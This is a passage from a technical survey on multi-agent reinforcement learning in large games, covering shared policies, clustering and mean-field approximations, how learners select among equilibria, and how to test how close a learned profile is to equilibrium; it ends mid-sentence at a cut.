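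A player's parameters are usually a better network input than its number. Two firms with costs of 3.1 and 3.2 probably need similar policies, and a network can use that similarity, which the labels 17 and 18 don't show. Zhong and colleagues add that players with different abilities and goals can disturb one another's learning even when the network knows which one it is acting for. Players that share a network also need the same observation and action formats. Padding the shorter lists is a common workaround, though Zhong and colleagues don't consider it a general one.

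### Dealing the roles at random

Vadori and colleagues also worked out what a shared network of this kind is learning. Suppose two people each submit a chess program, and a coin toss decides which program plays white. Chess gives the two sides different positions, but the contest between programs is symmetric, since each program must be ready for both. The same device works for any asymmetric game. Write Vᵢ(π′, π) for the payoff of player i if it uses the policy π′ and everyone else uses π. The payoff of the symmetrised game is the average over roles:

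V̂(π′, π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Vᵢ(π′, π)

Vadori and colleagues prove that the usual policy-gradient update of a shared network equals the gradient of V̂ with respect to π′, evaluated at π′ = π. Training the network is therefore self-play in the symmetrised game.

*Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations* (2022) shows that if the network's input identifies the role, the symmetric equilibria of the symmetrised game correspond to the Nash equilibria of the original game.

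Self-play reaches an approximate equilibrium of the symmetrised game in finitely many steps if the game has a property that Vadori and colleagues call extended transitivity. A game has this property if policies can be given a bounded "skill" score that rises by at least some fixed amount whenever a new policy gains more than ε against copies of the old one. Because the score is bounded, only finitely many such gains are possible. Rock-paper-scissors lacks this property, because paper would have to score higher than rock, scissors higher than paper, and rock higher than scissors.

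The symmetrised game also allows the use of tools for symmetric games that need less computation, such as PSRO with a single population. But a mixture then draws one stored policy for all the roles together, so it can't combine the firm's behaviour from one stored policy with the household's behaviour from another.

A more serious problem is that symmetrising the game dilutes individual deviation gains. Against a fixed profile, the best reply in the symmetrised game gains only the average of what each player could gain by deviating. If one of ten roles could gain 0.30 and the other nine could gain nothing, the average is 0.03, and a researcher who stops the search once the gain falls below 0.05 will accept the profile. With 99 households and one tax authority, the same 0.30 would average to 0.003.

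Averaging a role's gain over all roles also makes it harder to detect. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the worst-case standard error after k games is 0.5/√k, so a gain of 0.03 exceeds two standard errors only after about 1,100 games. A gain of 0.30, measured only in the role that has it, needs about 11. Measuring every role separately therefore solves the problem. A researcher can also deal the rare roles more often in training. This doesn't change the exact equilibria if the network can tell the roles apart, because a role's best response doesn't depend on how much weight the role has, as long as the weight is positive.

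### Clusters and twins

A researcher can shrink the game by grouping similar players instead of training a policy for every player. *Learning and Solving Many-Player Games through a Cluster-Based Representation* (Ficici, Parkes and Pfeffer, 2012) does this using recorded play, which may come from a simulator. It describes each player by the average payoff the player received from each action, then uses k-means to group the players into K clusters. Linear regression then estimates the payoff a member of each cluster gets from each action, given how often the members of every cluster choose each action.

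Solving the type-level game, with one player per cluster, can give the wrong answer because that player chooses for the whole cluster at once. Suppose ten people in a cluster each decide whether to go to a bar. Going gives a payoff of 4 if there is room and −6 if the bar is full, and staying at home gives 0. A single player who decides for all ten compares −6 with 0 and keeps everyone at home. This is not an equilibrium, because any one of the ten could gain 4 by going alone.

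Ficici and colleagues therefore give each cluster two players, called twins. When one twin's payoff is calculated, that twin stands for a single member and the other twin for the rest of the cluster. In the bar example, the single member gets 4 for going if the rest stay at home and −6 if they all go. With only these two cases, both twins go with probability 0.4 in the equilibrium where they play alike, which makes going and staying equally good. The fitted payoffs also reflect how much room the bar has. An equilibrium with matching twins always exists, by the argument Nash used for symmetric games. In that equilibrium, no individual gains by leaving its cluster's strategy, as long as the fitted payoffs are accurate.

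The main test had 100 vendors choosing between two locations. Vendors at the same location help or hurt one another by a different amount for each pair. The full game has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of actions, while the twins game with two clusters has 16. The table gives averages over all vendors and ten trials, each based on only 15 recorded rounds. Regret is measured against the vendor's best fixed location.

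| Method | Average payoff | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Each cluster repeats its best past action | −53.98 | 87.75 |
| Each vendor repeats its own best past action | −40.20 | 64.44 |
| Equilibrium with one player per cluster | −17.69 | 17.56 |
| Equilibrium with twins | −15.50 | 3.06 |

Adding the second player cut regret by more than 80% and barely changed the payoff, as one would expect if the clusters were about right and the incentives had been wrong. In a ten-person bar game, average regret ranged from 0.48 to 0.84 for the twins reduction, depending on the bar's capacity, and from 0.78 to 4.0 for the hierarchical reduction to two players. With five players, the hierarchical reduction had clearly lower regret than the twins reduction at one capacity and clearly higher regret at another.

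The method assumes that all players have the same actions and that payoffs are roughly linear in the clusters' behaviour. The regrets in the table are also averages, so a vendor assigned to the wrong cluster could gain much more by changing strategy than the table shows.

### The mean-field limit

In a very large cluster, a change by one member hardly affects the rest. A mean-field game models the limit of infinitely many players. *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games* (Laurière, 2025) names the two standard assumptions, homogeneity (all players have the same dynamics and payoffs) and anonymity (each player responds only to the distribution of the others' states).

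A single player then can't change the distribution, so it can treat the other players as a fixed sequence μ of distributions over time. An equilibrium is a pair (π, μ) in which π is a best response to μ, and μ is the sequence that results when everybody uses π. This replaces a game among N players with a single-player problem and a consistency condition. If N players all use π, none can gain more than some ε by switching strategy, and under suitable conditions ε shrinks to zero as N grows. *Decentralised Learning in Systems with Many, Many Strategic Agents* (Mguni, Jennings and Munoz de Cote, 2018) puts this error at order 1/√N and shows learning converging with thousands of identical players.

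The simplest algorithm alternates between finding a best response to the current μ and recomputing μ. Like self-play, this can fail to converge. The usual fixes are to average over the rounds, as in fictitious play, or to add an entropy bonus.

### Games that are nearly symmetric

Real players are never quite identical, and Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study how much their differences matter. Each of the N players has its own state, transition rule and reward, with the reward between 0 and 1 per step. They build a mean-field game from any such game by averaging each player's rules over every reordering of the other players, extending the result smoothly to all possible distributions, and then averaging over the players.

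Two numbers measure how far the original game is from this average. The first, α, is the largest difference between any player's transition probabilities and the averaged ones, summed over next states. The second, β, is the largest difference between any player's reward and the averaged reward. Both are zero in an exactly symmetric game. Because both are worst cases over all players and situations, one very different player, such as a tax authority among a thousand households, is enough to make them large.

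If all N players use the equilibrium policy of the averaged game, the most that any of them can gain by deviating is of the order

H²·S/√N + α·H²·S + β·H

where H is the number of steps and S = 1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1). L measures how strongly the population's next distribution reacts to its current one. If L is above 1, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the game. The proof gives a useful bound only when no player dominates, which means that each player's influence on the others must shrink like 1/N.

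The bound treats differences in reward far more gently than differences in dynamics. Over ten steps, where total payoffs run from 0 to 10, β = 0.1 contributes 1 to the error. An α of 0.1 contributes at least 10, which is the whole payoff range. (Both figures leave out constants.)

A program can learn in the averaged game without constructing it. In Yardim and He's algorithm, all players follow one policy in the original game. The program estimates the value of each action from the resulting play, then improves the policy with a regularised update much like magnetic mirror descent. Yardim and He prove an upper bound on the number of sampled games needed in "monotone" cases, where the players' transitions don't depend on one another and rewards fall with crowding. The bound grows as ε⁻⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by 64, but it doesn't depend on the number of players.

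Asymmetry causes a bias that no amount of training removes. With an entropy bonus of size τ, the bound includes the terms β/τ + τ. Their sum is smallest at τ = √β, where it equals 2√β, or about 0.63 for β = 0.1, before constants. A small asymmetry can therefore leave a much larger error in the guarantee.

The experiments went better than the bounds require:

- **Rock-paper-scissors with unequal rewards.** There were 2,000 players and ten steps, with α = 0 and β ≈ 0.1. The shared policy quickly reached low deviation gains, while separate policies struggled to converge.
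- **An epidemic.** 1,000 players who differed in susceptibility and in their dislike of isolation chose whether to go out, over 20 steps with α and β both near 0.1. The result was the same, although at that α the bound exceeds the payoff range unless its constants are small.
- **Taxis.** 1,000 taxis with individual preferences for regions served a grid with more than 2³⁰ states. A network that ignored the taxis' identities learned faster and earned more than networks that received an identity number, and separate networks did worst. Training took over 95% less time than with separate networks.

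The taxi result suggests that, when players differ only a little, learning a thousand individual behaviours can do more harm than good. But that comparison used average reward, which doesn't show how much a taxi with unusual preferences could gain by deviating.

### Several populations

Where players differ a lot, a single average is too crude, and the natural extension is one mean field for each type. Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, show how to choose the groups, even when no two players are alike. Their bound on the error has one part that shrinks as groups get larger and another that shrinks as the members of each group become more alike. To see the trade-off, suppose 1,000 players have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and set the two parts to 1/√(group size) and half the width of a group:

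| Groups | Error from finite size | Error from differences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.005 | 0.32 |

When the population is large enough that the finite-size part of the bound is negligible, choosing the groups comes close to the k-means problem, which gives some support to Ficici and colleagues' clustering heuristic. However, Cont and Hu bound only the average deviation gain, so a few unusual players in a large group are again diluted and barely affect the bound.

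The fixed-point search is harder with several populations because each population's distribution depends on the policies of every group. *Variational Contraction Conditions for Iterative Algorithms in Multi-Population Discrete-Time Regularized Mean-Field Games* (2026) studies when iterating with an entropy-like regulariser is guaranteed to converge. *Data-Driven Network LQG Mean Field Games with Heterogeneous Populations* (Zhu and Gao, 2026) learns strategies for populations linked by a network without knowing the players' dynamics, but only when those dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic. Laurière describes "major-minor" games for cases where one player, such as a tax authority, stays influential however large the crowd becomes. These games keep that player separate and replace only the small players with a distribution.

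*Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (Shao, Shen and Laurière, 2025) uses a similar model, but its equilibrium is between coalitions rather than individual players. Each population is a coalition whose members all follow a policy chosen to maximise the coalition's average reward. The paper proves that the solution for infinite coalitions is an approximate equilibrium between finite ones, with an error of order 1/√(coalition size). The proof requires the discount factor, multiplied by one plus the sum of two sensitivity constants, to be below 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, those constants must add up to less than about 0.11.

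In tests with two and four coalitions, their algorithms beat simpler learners by at least 30% on average in every game. In one game, a deep-learning version took 200 numbers as input, the distributions of two coalitions over a grid of 100 cells. They trained a best response for each coalition to measure its deviation gain, then averaged the gains over coalitions. As in the type-level game, these gains are for whole coalitions, so they can be zero even when every member would do better by deviating alone.

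## Which of several equilibria does the search reach?

A search can stop when no player gains much by changing its strategy alone. Many games have several strategy profiles that meet this condition, and the players may be far better off in one than in another. Deviation gains don't distinguish these profiles, because they are zero at every equilibrium. Which one the search reaches depends on where learning starts and how the players learn.

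### A stag hunt with two players and with ten

In a stag hunt, each player either hunts or takes a safe action. Hunting pays 4 if everybody hunts and 0 otherwise, and the safe action always pays 3. With two players, hunting yields 4p on average if the other player hunts with probability p, so it beats the safe action only if p is above 0.75. Both players hunting is an equilibrium, and so is both playing safe. (In a third, each hunts with probability 0.75, but learners drift away from it after almost any small disturbance.)

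The hunting equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning every player gets a higher payoff there than in the other equilibria. The safe equilibrium is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, this means its action is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to take either action. Here the safe action has an expected payoff of 3 against such an opponent, and hunting has an expected payoff of 2.

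Hunting is much riskier with more players. With ten, a hunter needs all nine others to hunt, so hunting is the better choice only if each of them hunts with probability above 0.75^(1/9), or about 0.97. If each of them hunts with probability 0.5, a hunter's average payoff is less than 0.01.

Learners respond to these current payoffs and don't compare equilibria. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting strategies from which a given learning rule reaches it. Two players who adjust their hunting probabilities by plain gradient ascent end up hunting only if their starting probabilities add up to more than 1.5, which is true of one eighth of all possible starting pairs. Neural-network policies usually start close to uniform play, which is well inside the basin of the safe equilibrium.

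With ten players whose starting probabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that hunting is initially the better choice for any of them is below one in a billion. Otherwise, they all hunt less, which makes hunting even less attractive. The search then ends at the safe equilibrium with a total gap of exactly zero, and every player gets 3 instead of the possible 4.

*Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) gives an upper bound on the chance that policy gradient finds the better equilibrium in a two-player stag hunt. The bound is the chance that at least one player starts above the threshold. For the payoffs here it is 44%, well above the true figure of 12.5% for plain gradient ascent.

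### What shapes the basins

In the same game, the share of starting points that lead to a given equilibrium can depend on the learning rule. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) considers a stag hunt in which hunting is the better choice only if the other player hunts with probability above 2/3. It calculates that the equilibrium where both players hunt attracts 26.4% of starting points under replicator dynamics, which raise the probability of actions that earn more than average. Under plain gradient ascent on the probabilities, the share is 22.2%.

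Learning rates also affect which equilibrium the search reaches. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players remember only whether both cooperated in the last round. For some discount factors and exploration rates, this game has two equilibria, one in which both players always defect and one in which they cooperate after mutual cooperation and defect otherwise. Each player keeps its policy fixed for a batch of rounds while it estimates what each action is worth, then moves the values that guide its behaviour a fraction α (the learning rate) of the way towards the new estimates.

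The fraction α does not affect which profiles are equilibria, but it changes how often the players reach each one. If α is small, a player changes its behaviour only when its drifting values cross, which happens sooner if the new best response has a large advantage. Lowering α therefore favours the equilibrium whose best responses have the larger advantages. That equilibrium can be cooperation or defection, depending on the payoffs and the discount factor.

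Exploration can make an equilibrium unreachable for the learners. Suppose that all ten stag hunters intend to hunt but act at random 10% of the time. Each then hunts 95% of the time, so a hunter's nine partners all hunt together 63% of the time, and hunting pays 2.52 on average. The safe action is now better, so the players leave the hunting equilibrium even if they started there. With two players, this would take more than 50% exploration.

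Garrido-Merchán finds the same effect in a cooperative game with equilibria worth 4 and 3. Independent learners that never stop exploring settle on the one worth 3 because a partner's mistakes reduce its payoff less, and neither more samples nor a larger network changes this. Three techniques can help by biasing the comparison between actions: starting with optimistic estimates, ignoring low payoffs early in training ("leniency"), and learning more slowly from bad results than from good ones ("hysteresis").

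In a game with movement, the equilibrium reached also depends on how hard each strategy is to discover. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) describes a grid game in which the stag chases the nearest player. During early random play, that player tends to meet the stag alone, and the learners come to avoid it. If the stag runs away instead, two players rarely catch it at the same moment, so they never learn to hunt. The paper also notes that the choice of function approximator can matter. Parameter sharing, for example, can rule out asymmetric equilibria.

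If no equilibrium is best for everyone, the basins determine who benefits. In Battle of the Sexes, plain gradient learners end up at Bach if their starting probabilities of choosing Bach add up to more than 1, and at Stravinsky if the sum is less than 1. If both friends start with a probability of 0.5, they are on the boundary, so noise in the first updates can determine whose favourite concert they attend. *Agentic Markets* (2025) maps a basin in this game and shows that it does not match the region where updates move the players closer to the equilibrium. For example, if the first friend always chooses Stravinsky and the second chooses Bach 90% of the time, the first update moves them closer to the Bach equilibrium, but they end up at Stravinsky.

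In methods that solve small games during training, such as Nash-Q and PSRO, the solver determines which equilibrium is selected. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that small estimation errors can change which equilibrium Nash-Q selects. The paper proposes always selecting the equilibrium with the highest total value and breaking ties by choosing the one whose worst-off player gets the most.

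### Changing the rewards during training

A simple way to steer the search is to train each player on the sum of everyone's payoffs. In the two-player stag hunt, this lowers the threshold for hunting from 0.75 to 0.375, so players who start by hunting with probability 0.5 learn to hunt. With ten players, the threshold falls only to 0.75, and players who start at 0.5 still end at the safe equilibrium.

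Reward randomisation, the method of the 2021 paper, trains players in copies of the game with randomly altered payoffs, some of which make cooperation easy to discover. It then tests the resulting policies in the original game and continues training there.

Altered rewards can also lead to a profile that isn't an equilibrium of the original game, as training on total payoff does in the prisoner's dilemma. The researcher therefore has to use the original payoffs to measure how much each player could gain by deviating from the final profile.

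### Anticipating how the others will learn

An ordinary policy-gradient learner treats the other players' current policies as fixed. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced LOLA, in which a player takes into account that the others are about to update. If the players' policies have parameters θ₁ and θ₂, player 1 maximises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = η·∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the players' expected payoffs and η is the size of the other player's expected step. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, player 1 can adjust its own policy to influence what player 2 learns.

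In the two-player stag hunt, let p₁ and p₂ be the hunting probabilities. Player 2's next step is η(4p₁ − 3), so it will hunt more often if player 1 does. Working through the derivative gives player 1 the slope

4p₂ − 3 + η(32p₁ − 12)

Without anticipation, the slope is 4p₂ − 3. With anticipation and η = 0.1, players who hunt equally often need to start above only 0.58 to end up hunting, and the basin of the hunting equilibrium grows from 12.5% to about 35% of starting points.

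The effect almost vanishes with ten players. A player who switches from never hunting to always hunting raises another player's expected payoff from hunting by only 4 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.016, if the other eight each hunt with probability 0.5. The safe action gives 3, so no player has much influence on what the others will learn.

LOLA's best-known result is in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that LOLA players learn tit-for-tat there, usually copying the other player's previous move. The method needs the other players' parameters or a model of them, which is not a problem in a simulator. A more basic problem is that each LOLA player assumes the other is an ordinary learner, which is false if both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) reports that LOLA can move players away from stable points of the original game. Earlier researchers suspected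 that the inconsistent assumption was the cause, but *COLA* proves that even consistent updates need not preserve such points. *LOQA* (2024) lists several successors to LOLA, including stable opponent shaping, which mixes LOLA with a more cautious rule to obtain convergence guarantees.

Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, turn the idea into an explicit method of selection. They choose an outside criterion, such as total payoff, which marks some stable equilibria as targets. They then ask how likely the learners are to enter a region around a target from which ordinary policy gradient is certain to converge to it. Their algorithm, Meta-MAPG, looks several updates ahead and adds two corrections to the ordinary gradient. One accounts for a player's effect on its own future learning, and the other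 for its effect on the others' learning. Over 100 runs per method, the players reached the cooperative outcome this often:

| Update | Stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With the effect on a player's own learning | 27% | 8% |
| With the effect on the others' learning | 42% | 32% |
| With both | 42% | 37% |

All of the gain in the stag hunt, and most of it in the prisoner's dilemma, comes from the effect on the other players. The confidence intervals for the stag hunt overlap slightly, but a separate test on a grid of 441 starting points supports the result. Meta-MAPG succeeded from 72 points where ordinary learning usually failed, and the reverse never happened. Ordinary policy gradient did no better when given equally large early updates.

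The theory requires that, near the equilibrium, the correction points towards the target. Shcherbinin and colleagues found indirect evidence of this in the stag hunt, but nothing guarantees it in other games. The results with neural networks were weak. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, every method had a median return of zero. The version with only the effect on others had the highest average return, mainly because of one exceptional run out of 25. The other tests with neural networks showed no clear difference between the methods.

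### Maximising welfare while limiting regret

Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-Actor-Critic*, aim for a correlated equilibrium with a high total payoff. They use swap regret, which measures how much a player would have gained by replacing one of its actions with another every time it played it. If every player's average swap regret goes to zero, the distribution of play approaches a correlated equilibrium. This doesn't determine which one, so the algorithm solves

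maximise Σᵢ Qᵢ, subject to Mᵢ ≤ δ for every player i

where Qᵢ is player i's estimated long-run payoff, Mᵢ is the size of its estimated swap regret and δ is a tolerance. A penalty on each player's regret rises while that regret is above δ and falls otherwise. Because players can't regret actions they have never tried, training begins with a period of heavy exploration without the penalty.

In the repeated stag hunt, this method reached the hunting equilibrium, while the baselines, including MADDPG and MAPPO, tended to reach the safe one. In Harvest, where apples regrow only if players leave some unpicked, its total reward was 134, against 117 for MAPPO and 94 for QMIX. Rewards were more equal under MAPPO. On an index that combines total reward with equality, the new method scored 99.4 ± 2.7 and MAPPO 95.5 ± 7.6 over five runs, so the difference is not clear.

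The evidence that these outcomes are equilibria is weaker. The measure of remaining regret comes from the same critic that guides training, and covers only single changes of action. Lee and colleagues also count mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as a success, though it isn't a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game. In the repeated game, it can be an equilibrium only if players can punish defection and don't know which round is last. The method works only with discrete actions.

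### Leaving unsatisfactory equilibria more often

Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, let the players' dissatisfaction do the selecting. Each player has a belief about how the others play and uses a slightly randomised best response to it for a block of rounds. It then runs a statistical test of whether the others' observed actions fit the belief. If they don't, the player draws a new belief at random. If they do, it still draws a new one with probability

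ξ^f(u)

where u is its expected payoff, f is an increasing function and ξ is a small number. Suppose that f(u) = u and ξ = 0.1. In the two-player stag hunt, a player whose belief passes the test abandons it with probability 1/1,000 at the safe equilibrium and 1/10,000 at the hunting equilibrium. The hunting equilibrium is therefore harder to disturb, and its advantage grows as ξ shrinks.

Yang and Wu prove that, as ξ goes to zero, the players spend almost all their time at approximate Nash equilibria that maximise the lowest f(u) among the players. The result covers finite games, including those whose only equilibria are mixed, provided that the players' beliefs are fine-grained enough and the tests accurate enough. But it describes a long-run limit, which could take extremely long to reach. Even with 11 possible beliefs about each opponent's hunting probability, a player in the ten-player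 game has 11⁹, or about 2.4 billion, possible beliefs about the other nine.

The function f determines whom the selection favours. In Battle of the Sexes, both pure equilibria give the worse-off friend 1, so the rule ranks them equally. If the second friend uses f(u) = u − 0.1, the lowest value is 0.9 at the first friend's favourite concert and 1 at the second friend's, so the rule selects the second friend's favourite. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs could have the same effect on selection, even though it changes nobody's incentives.

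### Targets that change smoothly with the payoffs

A solver that picks an equilibrium at each step can switch to a very different one after a small change in payoffs. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz et al., 2026) gives an example in which two players each get 1 if both choose the first action, α if both choose the second, and 0 if they differ. A rule that always picks the better equilibrium switches both players' actions when α rises from 0.99 to 1.01. A learner that estimates payoffs with errors of that size may switch back and forth during training.

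Their alternative is a risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium. Players get a bonus for randomness, as in an ordinary quantal response equilibrium, and they also guard against others not playing as expected. If the bonus and the caution are both strong enough, the equilibrium is unique, and an error in the payoffs changes the policies by at most a constant times that error.

The unique equilibrium may give the players lower payoffs, though. In the two-player stag hunt, a randomness bonus τ above about 0.28 leaves just one quantal response equilibrium, and in it the players almost never hunt. The limiting logit equilibrium of this game is also the safe one, in which neither player hunts. Risk aversion favors the safe equilibrium too, since a strongly risk-averse player may refuse to hunt even if the other player hunts 95% of the time.

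Gonzales and colleagues observed this trade-off in a stag hunt on a grid, where each player received 4 for hunting together and 2 for the safe action. The least risk-averse learners hunted together and earned a team return of about 60, while the most risk-averse chose the safe action and earned about 20. In Overcooked, where players must keep to a division of labour, their method and an ordinary quantal response version both earned more than a method that solved for a Nash equilibrium at every step. The researchers attribute this to inconsistent choices by the Nash solver.

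*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to teams of language models, where one model may follow a plan to divide up the work while another expects a debate. Each model gets its own randomness bonus, which can vary with the situation. The equilibrium is unique if the bonuses outweigh the models' influence on one another, but this condition can be too strict for large models, so Xie and colleagues treat it mainly as a design principle. On reasoning and planning tasks, *DICE* was more accurate than comparable methods by an average of 4.3 percentage points with frozen models and 8.5 with fine-tuned models. These gains show better teamwork but don't measure how close the models are to equilibrium.

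### Who chooses the criterion?

A critic could object that steering shows what the researcher would like players to do rather than what players with these incentives would do. Shcherbinin and colleagues acknowledge that total payoff, fairness and robustness can conflict, and that their method doesn't determine which to prefer.

A selection rule that seems fair can also have unwelcome results. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) extends the hypothesis-testing method to Markov games and applies it to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. The rule again favours the worst-off player, here the firm with the lowest profit. If firms are patient, remember enough and can monitor one another's output accurately, every firm earns more in every long-run outcome than the least profitable firm earns in the competitive equilibrium. With identical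 firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly. An economist who used this rule to predict prices would find collusion partly because of the rule itself, which doesn't count customers' losses because customers are not players in the model.

Steering can also keep learning from reaching an equilibrium. A correction like Meta-MAPG's usually isn't zero at a Nash equilibrium, so if it stays on, learning may settle at a nearby point instead. Shcherbinin and colleagues address this by switching the correction off after it has steered the players. Ordinary policy gradient then converges to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, as long as the players are already in the right region. In the stag hunt, 42.5% of runs with this schedule ended in cooperation, about the same as with a permanent correction. With neural networks in Overcooked, switching the correction off at a fixed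 time failed in all 25 runs.

If nothing steers the search, the starting policies, exploration and learning rates determine which equilibrium it reaches. A researcher who wants a good convention for a team of robots can reasonably pick the best equilibrium and steer towards it, provided that the final check uses the original payoffs. To predict the behaviour of independent firms or households, it is safer to run the search from many starting points with several learning rules and report how often each outcome occurs, since separate runs of a simulated economy can settle on different outcomes. Those frequencies still depend on the algorithms' basins of attraction, and real firms may learn in other ways.

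## How can one tell how close a result is to equilibrium?

Whichever equilibrium a search heads for, the researcher has to check how close the final profile came. In a small game, a computer can go through every alternative and calculate each deviation gain exactly. In a large one, the usual check is the test that Albrecht and colleagues describe, with a learned policy in place of the exact best response:

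1. Freeze every player's policy.
2. Pick one player and train a new policy for it against the frozen others, using the game's original payoffs without any bonus for randomness.
3. Play a fresh batch of games with the new policy and another with the old one, and subtract the average payoffs.
4. Repeat for each of the other players.

### Why the test gives only a lower bound

If π̂ᵢ is the policy that training found for player i, the measured gain is

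ĝᵢ = uᵢ(π̂ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)

Apart from sampling noise, the measured gain ĝᵢ can't exceed the true gain gᵢ, because a best response earns at least as much as any other policy. The largest ĝᵢ is therefore a lower bound on ε. For example, a measured gain of 0.3 rules out a 0.1-Nash equilibrium, but a measured gain of zero doesn't prove that the profile is an equilibrium, since the learner may have been too weak to find an improvement.

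*Approximate exploitability* measures how much such a learner misses in two-player games where the exact answer is known. Its responder combines reinforcement learning with a search that looks ahead from the current position and draws the opponent's hidden cards according to the frozen policy. In Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, it found between 86% and 99.6% of the true total gap. The paper also tests it on a simplified form of two-player no-limit poker, alongside local best response, an older poker method that looks only a short way ahead and assumes the opponent will keep calling. The table gives the total gap each method found, in big blinds per game.

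| Frozen policy | True gap | Learned responder | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each method missed about a third of the gap against one of these very weak opponents. Every figure is a valid lower bound, so a researcher with figures from both methods can use the larger one for each policy.

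The learned test took 150 seconds in Leduc poker, about five million times as long as an exact calculation, so it makes sense only where an exact calculation is impossible. Playing against existing programs takes less computing but reveals less. In Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium policy won only 30% of what a best response could have won from a poorly trained opponent.

### Budget, starting point and random seeds

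Suppose a player can gain only by making ten particular moves in a row, with four options at each move, and gets no reward for partial success. Random play finds the sequence about once in a million games. A training run of 10,000 games has a 1% chance of finding it, and ten such runs together have a 9% chance. One run of a million games has a 61% chance. The shorter tests would nearly always measure a gain of zero, however large the true gain is.

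*Approximate exploitability* describes a similar result in chess, where a responder was trained against AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by self-play. The responder learned to beat a version with 50,000 training steps but no version with 100,000 or more. According to the paper, a responder starting from random weights never won a game against the stronger versions, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper suggests starting the responder from networks already trained on the game through self-play.

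In Go, the responder learned to beat a version of AlphaZero that had won every game against two established Go programs. It steered the game towards final positions that AlphaZero misjudged. Giving AlphaZero more time to search made the exploit slower to find but did not remove it. So a curve of the responder's measured gain against its training budget is more informative than the final gain alone, especially if the curve is still rising.

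It is sensible to train one responder starting from a copy of the frozen policy and another from scratch. The first already plays competently but may find only small variations on what that policy does. The second can find something quite different, but it may not learn to play at all.

Using a stronger exploiter can change which of two results looks better. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) tests policies for the version of Diplomacy without negotiation by setting one exploiter against six copies of the same network. Against exploiters that used only a few samples of the frozen policy, two of the reinforcement-learning agents were harder to exploit than an agent trained to imitate human play. Against the best exploiter found for each agent, it was less clear which agents were harder to exploit.

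Each seed gives a valid lower bound, so the right summary is the maximum over seeds. Averaging in the failed runs weakens the bound. But picking the maximum biases the estimate upward. If ten responders have a true gain of zero and each estimate has a standard error of 0.01, the highest estimate will be about 0.015 on average. Evaluating the selected responder in new games removes this bias.

A test also needs evidence that its responder can find a weakness when there is one. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) provides such evidence for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a small three-player version, the researchers trained a separate responder for each seat against frozen copies of Solly. The responders earned about 1.0 per round against a Solly with only 10,000 training steps and about 0.25 against much later versions. Since they could learn to exploit a weak policy,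 the fall to 0.25 probably reflects real improvement in Solly. The paper acknowledges that 0.25 is still only a lower bound on what a best response could earn. Both figures are payoffs, so calculating a deviation gain requires subtracting what Solly itself earns in the same seat, which need not be zero if position matters.

In a mean-field game, the deviating player's problem is often small enough for an exact check. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (2025) uses dynamic programming to find the true best response, rather than relying on a neural Q-learner. *Bench-MFG* (2026) compares PPO, a neural Q-learner and exact best responses as ways to find a best response during the search, then evaluates all the results with the same exact calculation.

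### What an upper bound needs

To show that ε is small, a researcher has to show that no player can gain much by switching to any other strategy, including those that nobody tried. Testing only the strategies that the search used can make ε look too small. Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018), in *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, call this the false precision problem. For example, a program that lets bidders in an auction bid only zero will immediately find an equilibrium with ε = 0, because it permits no better bid. The paper therefore separates a fast, approximate search from a verification phase that considers every possible bid.

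Auctions are good for developing such methods because a bidder often makes just one decision. Each bidder knows its own value for the goods but only the probabilities of the others' values. In an ε-Bayes-Nash equilibrium, no bidder can raise its expected payoff by more than ε by bidding differently, whatever its value.

Checking a finite list of values can miss profitable deviations. For example, two bidders compete for one item, the higher bid wins, and the winner pays its bid. Their values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. Suppose the second bidder does so, but the first rounds its value down to the nearest tenth before halving it. A program that checks the first bidder only at the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on finds no gain from changing its bid, because the bid is optimal at those values. But when its value is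 just under 0.3, the first bidder bids 0.10 when about 0.15 would be best, and gives up almost 0.005 in expected payoff.

Bosshard and colleagues close this hole with a geometric argument. For a fixed bid, a bidder's expected payoff is

value × probability of winning − expected payment

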